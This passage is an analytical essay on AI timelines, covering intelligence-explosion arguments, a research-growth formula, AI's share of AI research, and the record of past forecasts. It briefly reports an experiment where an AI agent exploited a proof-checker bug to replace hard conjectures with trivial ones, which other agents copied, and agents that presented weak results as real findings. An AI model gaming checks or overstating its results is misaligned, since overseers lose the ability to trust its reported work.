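Ramez Naam, who doubts METR's trend, once used computational complexity to argue against runaway intelligence. The difficulty of many problems grows much faster than their size. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

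In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent mind. Gwern thinks the larger mistake is assuming that computing power is fixed. Even if each increase in intelligence requires more computation, an AI with access to more computers can still achieve it.

Gwern also disputes the broader argument that hard problems leave little room for one thinker to outdo another. Complexity theory usually concerns exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a famous hard problem, but by 2007 programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. And even if difficulty increases at the same rate for two solvers, one can still be a thousand times as fast as the other.

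A small advantage can also have large consequences. Someone with a 53% chance of winning each of 1,001 independent contests has about a 97% chance of winning most of them. Gwern gives the example of investing, where an extra 1% a year is worth a fortune to a billionaire.

Whether such an advantage would be decisive depends on its size and on how often it counts. Over fifty years, an extra 1% a year leaves an investor with about 1.6 times as much money as a rival, which is a large lead but wouldn't ruin the rival. In real contests, the weaker side can also learn, cooperate, refuse to play or use an AI of its own. Approximation also fails for some tasks, such as guessing an encryption key. Gwern is right that complexity theory doesn't rule out a decisive advantage for AI. To show that AI would have one, somebody would have to examine particular contests, and the theory is of very little help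 with those.

### Four routes and seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could use more computing power with current methods, or they could find new methods. Large groups of AI systems could divide up work and be more capable together than any one of them alone. AI could also improve AI. All four could happen at once.

A group of AI systems might be superintelligent even if no single system were better than a person. If AI stopped at the human level but became cheap, companies could run millions of fast copies, and the researchers find it hard to argue that this wouldn't be superintelligence. They admit that nobody knows how well such groups would work together, or on which problems.

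They also list seven possible bottlenecks, each with something that might relieve it:

| What could slow or stop progress | What might relieve it |
|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Simulations, AI-generated data, methods that learn from less |
| Growth takes too much money, energy or hardware | Income from AI, more efficient systems |
| Current neural networks can't reach the goal | New methods, which AI may help to find |
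| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers |
| AI can only recombine human concepts | Learning from the physical world, large groups of AI systems |
| Nobody can score superhuman work reliably | AI that helps with the scoring |
| Accidents or public opposition lead to a deliberate slowdown | Competition between companies and between countries |

Scoring a model's work gets harder above the human level. A developer can train a model to do what experts do because experts can tell good work from bad. When the work is too difficult for them to judge, training may reward answers that merely look right. Chess and formal proofs avoid this problem because the rules of chess determine who won and a program can check a formal proof.

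Even a proof checker can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers but had no way to stop the cheating.

The researchers don't claim to know which bottlenecks would stop progress and which would only slow it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build such systems, but sceptics could draw many arguments from their list.

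### Recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing, gave the best-known argument that machine intelligence could rise rapidly. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

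His argument leaves out how difficult each improvement is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a formula that economists use for research in general. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^c

A is the level of the technology, R is the research effort, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The number b measures how much harder progress gets as the technology improves, and c measures how much extra effort helps. If c is 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the rate of progress.

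In the formula, A must be a quantity with a true zero and a unit, and quality of thought has neither. Cunningham and colleagues instead measure A by algorithmic efficiency. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, so A rose about 700-fold by that measure.

When people do the research, R depends on how many researchers there are. Now suppose AI supplies all the effort and R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then

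(dA/dt) ÷ A = A^(c−b)

Growth accelerates as the technology improves if c is greater than b, and slows if c is smaller, even though the AI keeps getting better at research. Good's conclusion therefore holds only if extra effort speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

The table shows an example of each case, in which the first doubling of A takes 12 months. In the middle column, AI keeps improving but the computing power for experiments stays fixed. After three doublings the researchers, human or AI, can't test ideas any faster, so R stops rising.

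| Doubling of A | c = 1, b = 0.5 | Same, but experiments limit R after three doublings | c = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 6 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 8.5 | 48 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 12 | 68 |
| First ten together (1,024-fold) | 3.3 years | 15 years | 75 years |

In the first case the doublings get shorter so quickly that A would become infinite after 41 months, which is impossible, so the formula must stop applying before then. The middle column shows that with fixed computing power, progress slows down instead of speeding up. For a similar reason, Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible without more computing power, even with better algorithms. The supply of computing power is still growing, so this limit would matter most if AI research suddenly went much faster than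 companies could build data centres.

Growth in the last column is slow but doesn't stop. Princeton CITP gives another example of growth without an explosion. If designing machines is like chess, where exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains in rating, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. But those linear gains were enough for chess programs to surpass the world champion, so a reason to doubt an explosion doesn't by itself show that AI will stay at or below the human level.

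Walsh also argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving at it. In 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that hadn't helped anyone design better neural networks. People also find it easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by treating the feedback as a chain. Better algorithms have to make AI more capable, and more capable AI has to speed up research. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discoveries by 0.6%, then a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discoveries by only 0.3%. In this example, growth accelerates only if b is below 0.3.

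### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that its growth would then keep accelerating until AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one version, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months and then goes to infinity. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 model that fitted earlier population growth and predicted that the world's population, now a little over eight billion, would be infinite by 2026.

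Thorstad thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders don't have it. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, assumes that a more intelligent designer is proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. He points out that Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

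Thorstad's best evidence is that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Genewein and colleagues reply that AI can supply the extra effort. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes decades, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because his argument is about b and theirs is about R. Difficulty rises with progress rather than time, so faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the formula, the outcome still depends on whether c exceeds b, which neither argument settles.

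Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement, and that hardware will run into physical limits. Both are good reasons to doubt that AI could become vastly more intelligent within days or weeks. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could go well beyond human level over a decade or two, because a bottleneck delays progress but doesn't determine how far it goes.

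Thorstad's last objection is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. He cites chess, Go and weather forecasting, and writes that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. A year later METR published one, the time horizon, which has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, about as fast as effective compute. Thorstad could answer that hours of human work are only one possible scale, and that most of the tasks are ones a program can score. But his general claim that performance always lags far behind computing power is harder to defend than it was in 2024.

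### AI doing AI research

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need an outside check.

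Even if these figures are accurate, they measure a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. That may still be compatible with METR's very rough estimate of a doubling if the faster pace was temporary.

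OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human help. In July, OpenAI had said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this.

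Most tests of AI research ability give agents a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model. Agents already do better than experts on some of these tests. Some researchers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences, but conference reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would fail a second review.

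Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours they had given up their most ambitious goals. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

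GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions with OpenAI's software, failed in almost all the same ways. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. One of the researchers, Arvind Narayanan, had already argued that real-world experience limits AI progress. The researchers have released most of the material so that others can judge it. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra, and METR has since found some improvement in judgement when designing AI tests.

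The results fit the companies' figures fairly well. An agent that can do all the engineering in a project saves researchers a lot of time. But if it can't tell which results are worth having, people still have to decide, and their decisions become the bottleneck as everything else speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI capability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came out, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to about 2.4-fold, compared with about fourfold at 15%.

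By this estimate, AI is speeding up its own development but couldn't keep accelerating it alone. The estimate is rough because engineers can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The researchers add that the gain per point has been rising. A better estimate would require knowing how quickly algorithms improve inside the companies, how they divide their research budgets between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies could publish this, but so far outsiders have had to estimate most of it.

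## Biases on both sides and the record of forecasts

Nobody outside the AI companies can accurately measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, so anyone who gives a date for human-level AI relies partly on judgement. Sceptics say people's judgement leans towards early dates because they are used to chips improving exponentially. If the sceptics are right, past forecasts should have been too early, and forecasters should have based their dates on hardware progress.

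### The failures of the 1950s and 1960s

The best-known forecasts were too early. *What AI Still Can't Do* (Dörfler, 2021) lists four predictions that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1957 for the next ten years: a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important theorem and compose music of considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would be computer programs. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, and in 2021 Dörfler thought the other three were still "nowhere near".

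In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced these predictions to their original sources and found that later writers often exaggerate them. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This was the most extreme prediction of the period, but it may not be genuine. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

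Many computer scientists were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them in Britain and the United States, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median date was about 2014. That was also too early, but nobody can know by how much until such a system exists.

Some forecasters kept moving their dates. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would happen in 1978. By 1970 he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive around 1994, give or take ten years.

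But these early forecasts don't support the sceptics' explanation. Simon made his predictions before Gordon Moore described his trend in 1965. According to the histories that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that chess contained the core of human thought, so a program that mastered it would be close to having a mind. They were generalising from a few early programs. Moravec is a better example of the bias sceptics describe, because he reasoned from hardware when he suggested in 1978 that machines might match people within about ten years.

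The failed forecasts also come mostly from one period. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, centered on expert systems, which used hand-written rules to do narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. Many of those products disappointed their buyers, but those disappointments don't count as failed forecasts of human-level AI.

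### First steps and temporary exponentials

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a better explanation of the early optimism. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she attributes it to the first-step fallacy, a term she takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. When a machine does something impressive, people assume the whole field has moved closer to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

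A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon, but climbing taller trees will never take it there. The comparison applies to AI only if current methods stop working short of human level. Mitchell's examples included people calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. That example is now a poor one, because developers got from GPT-3 to today's models largely by extending the same method, and those models complete some tasks that take people days. The models could still stop short of human level, but GPT-3 was clearly more of an advance than the comparison implies.

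Mitchell also warns that names can mislead researchers and the public. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. The names of benchmarks can mislead in the same way. By 2021 programs had outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", and headlines announced that computers read better than humans. The tests covered only a narrow kind of reading, and in some of them a program could use statistical shortcuts to find the answers.

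Rodney Brooks (2017) argues that people who have lived with Moore's law mistakenly assume that everything in technology, including AI, improves in the same way. He calls this mistake "exponentialism". An exponential trend can end when it reaches a physical limit or when customers decide that they have enough, and some trends were never exponential.

Brooks's example is the iPod. From 2003 to 2007, the memory in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160, and Brooks used to extend the trend when raising money for his MIT laboratory. If the trend had continued, a $400 iPod would have had about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The most memory available in an iPhone that year was 256 gigabytes, because people had stopped asking for more once the device could hold their whole music collection.

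METR's time horizon rests on more than five data points, but nobody has identified a process that makes it double, the way shrinking transistors made room for more of them. It could therefore stop growing without much warning. Lack of demand is less likely to stop it than it was for the iPod, since an employer who can get a day's work from an AI system would usually want a week's work too.

Brooks also wrote in 2017 that the success of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was an isolated event thirty years in the making, and that no law governs how often such events happen. He was right that there is no such law, but METR has since fitted a doubling time to seven years of models, so he underestimated how far this one method would go.

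### Reasons to guess too late

When psychologists have tested how people extend exponential trends, the usual error has been underestimation, the opposite of exponentialism. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people series such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them first didn't help.

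Later studies found the same error outside the laboratory. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to think coronavirus cases grew by a steady amount each day. Warning people about the mistake reduced it in this case.

These experiments are about guessing by eye. A forecaster who draws a straight line through a trend on a logarithmic scale avoids the problem. And a low guess is an error only if the growth continues. A guess of 300 gigabytes for 2017, based on the iPod figures available in 2007, would have been much closer than Brooks's extrapolation.

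Another habit, which AI researchers call the AI effect, is to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Many of these researchers once thought that great chess required most of what makes people intelligent, but when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people called its play mere calculation. This was partly reasonable, because Deep Blue had shown that a machine could play superb chess and do nothing else. The habit becomes a bias when a sceptic replaces every test that a machine passes and never says which test would be enough.

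Sceptics also make the opposite of the first-step fallacy when they notice something that AI can't do and assume it will take decades. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student after a month's course, and that AI was therefore a long way from doing AI research. He was right about the programs of 2017, but nine years later Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. Dörfler counted proving an important theorem among the things AI was "nowhere near" doing. By September 2026 AI models had solved every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, which is much closer to finding an important theorem, although other people set the problems.

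### Who gains from a forecast

AI companies benefit from predicting early dates, because investors are more willing to pay for data centres if they expect AI to do most office work within a few years. The companies' forecasts therefore need outside support. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind called it "plausible" that powerful AI would exist by 2030. They meant AI that equals the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They gave no probability, and used the date to argue for having safety measures ready early, which would make sense even if the chance were only 10%.

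Critics have interests too. Yann LeCun, who says language models can't lead to human-level AI, has founded a company to develop an alternative. Brooks has founded several robot companies, whose products have to work with the technology available at the time. People who are paid for scarce expertise have reason to hope that machines won't soon provide it. And anyone known for the view that human-level AI is near, or that it is far off, loses something by giving up that view.

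Someone's interests may explain why they favour a date, but they don't show how far off that date is. Past forecasts are a better guide to that.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined more than the famous failures. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with superhuman AI, had compiled by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year at which the forecaster gave even odds.

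Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 whose dates had passed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make the subject seem important and far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can check. But some of this pattern could come from how the predictions in the database were selected, since people who expect AI in 150 years have little reason to publish a prediction.

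Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over fifty years, about 20% would fall in that ten-year window by chance, so the data don't support the idea.

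Their most quoted result was that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, and it rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had probably misread a column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, and they took it to show whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by their actual field:

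| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups were small, but people trying to build general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more about it, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that work. The forecasters also weren't independent of one another. About 70% of the individual forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or the people Alexander Kruel interviewed.

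Armstrong and Sotala explain why some trends are much easier to predict than AI. They call steady work by many people "grind", and their best example is Moore's law, where the efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a smooth curve. Progress that depends on "insight" has no such curve, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. People who base AI forecasts on hardware treat AI progress as grind, so they need to argue that no important insight is missing. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out this argument.

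### Forecasts that people have checked

More recent forecasts are easier to score, because many are about benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI specialist said 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and the specialists 8.6%. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on its current panel also seemed to be underestimating progress substantially.

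The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as that much detail allowed. Its timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly, so it is fairer to judge the forecast by the pace of events than by the plot.

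Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events that span two years in the AI 2027 scenario would take about three. The figure is 58% to 66% if each category of prediction gets equal weight, and 75% if the individual predictions are averaged. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70% to 90%, after leaving out some older predictions. They were grading their own predictions, but they published the estimates for others to check.

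Ramez Naam is harsher on *AI 2027* because he compares it with the tasks that AI companies give their own agents. By that standard, he says, it overestimates the length of task that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Even that gap is less than seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But he also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models can do with 80% success is growing much more slowly than that rate, so the gap is widening.

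Neither record shows that one side is always biased. The superforecasters' date for one contest result was ten years too late, and *AI 2027* predicted progress perhaps a third too fast. A benchmark is easier to reach than the economy-wide changes in a scenario like *AI 2027*, so both errors could come from treating benchmarks and economic changes as more alike than they are.

### A forecast that moved several times in a year

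The AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. The group defines an automated coder as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a new method. They estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies, subtract one so that no effect counts as zero, and assume that the result keeps doubling:

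months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, and their answers imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Those numbers give a date of June 2027. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. A present speed-up of 1.04 with the five-month doubling time gives a date of spring 2030.

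The group got similar dates by extending trends in time horizons and company revenue, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, though Lifland had seen the simplified version's results. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its chance of an automated coder by 2030 from 70% to 60%.

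Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale that is a speed-up from AI of

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as AI that would make a company willing to dismiss all its human researchers. Their methods give medians from February 2027 to mid-2028.

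In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If METR's evidence is ten times as likely with a real speed-up as without one, a 4% chance rises to only 29%. The forecasters could answer that the surprise shows their model was wrong, so its 4% deserves little weight, but they haven't settled why it was wrong, and much of the new evidence comes from one company. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

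The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates move in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

### What the current forecasts are about

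Published forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive range from 2027 into the next century. The table includes the July 2026 forecasts for two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. It also includes two results from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
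| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Same |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes four tests, including school mathematics and an old video game | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system that passes four harder tests, including building a model car | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
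| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

The AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording of a question affects forecasts. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast date for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. The researchers asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought more obstacles to mind. Answers also imply later dates when people are asked for the chance of AI by a certain year than when they are asked for the year in which the chance reaches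 50%.

The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Its experts gave that an 80% chance, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the median without that assumption must be later.

Different definitions explain the four years between the two Metaculus dates, and probably most of the gap in the AI Impacts survey. They can't explain why Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over all white-collar work about twenty years before the institute's experts do, because the AI Futures Project sets the higher standard. Its AI has to match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Part of the difference is timing, since the institute questioned its panel in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. Most of the rest seems to be a real disagreement about whether AI research will soon speed itself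 up.

Hardware plays a smaller part in these forecasts than the charge of bias suggests. The AI Futures Project includes the growth of computing power in its model and expects that growth to slow. But it defines the level AI has to reach in terms of programming speed-ups, time horizons and revenue, none of which measures chips. Metaculus, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute collect opinions from people who can use any method, including extending Moore's law.

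AI Impacts' respondents have also stopped placing human-level AI a fixed number of years away. Their date for machines that can do every task hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, a year after ChatGPT came out, it moved up to 2047. The researchers may have learned something important from new systems, or they may have overreacted to one impressive product.

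### A check for bias

A forecaster on either side can look for bias by writing down what the forecast measures, what connects the measurement to the conclusion, how well that connection has worked before, and what result would change the forecast. The table does this for Eder's 1994 extrapolation from chips and three later views:

| | What it measures | Connection to the conclusion | How the connection has done | What should change the forecast |
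|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eder | Operations per second | A computer as powerful as a brain will be as intelligent | Supercomputers passed Moravec's early estimates without human-level AI | He could always raise his estimate of the brain |
| AI Futures Project | How much AI speeds up programming | The speed-up will keep doubling until companies don't need programmers | Less than two years of data, mostly from staff surveys | The speed-up stops growing |
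| Naam | Success on real tasks inside AI companies | Real work will keep lagging far behind benchmarks | Less than a year of data | The horizon on real tasks starts to catch up |
| Brooks | What AI can't yet do | Missing abilities need insights that nobody can schedule | Right about the 1960s, wrong about reading code | Existing methods supply the missing abilities |

Eder's forecast is the weakest because no result before the predicted date could count against it. The others are open to correction, but their records are short or mixed, so none justifies much confidence in a particular year.

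The same figures could test both Naam's view and the AI Futures Project's in 2027. OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks in autumn 2026. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will pass two hours by autumn 2027, and Naam will have good reason to change his mind. If it is still under half an hour by then, and nobody has agreed to a slowdown, the AI Futures Project will have to explain how a superhuman researcher could arrive by December.
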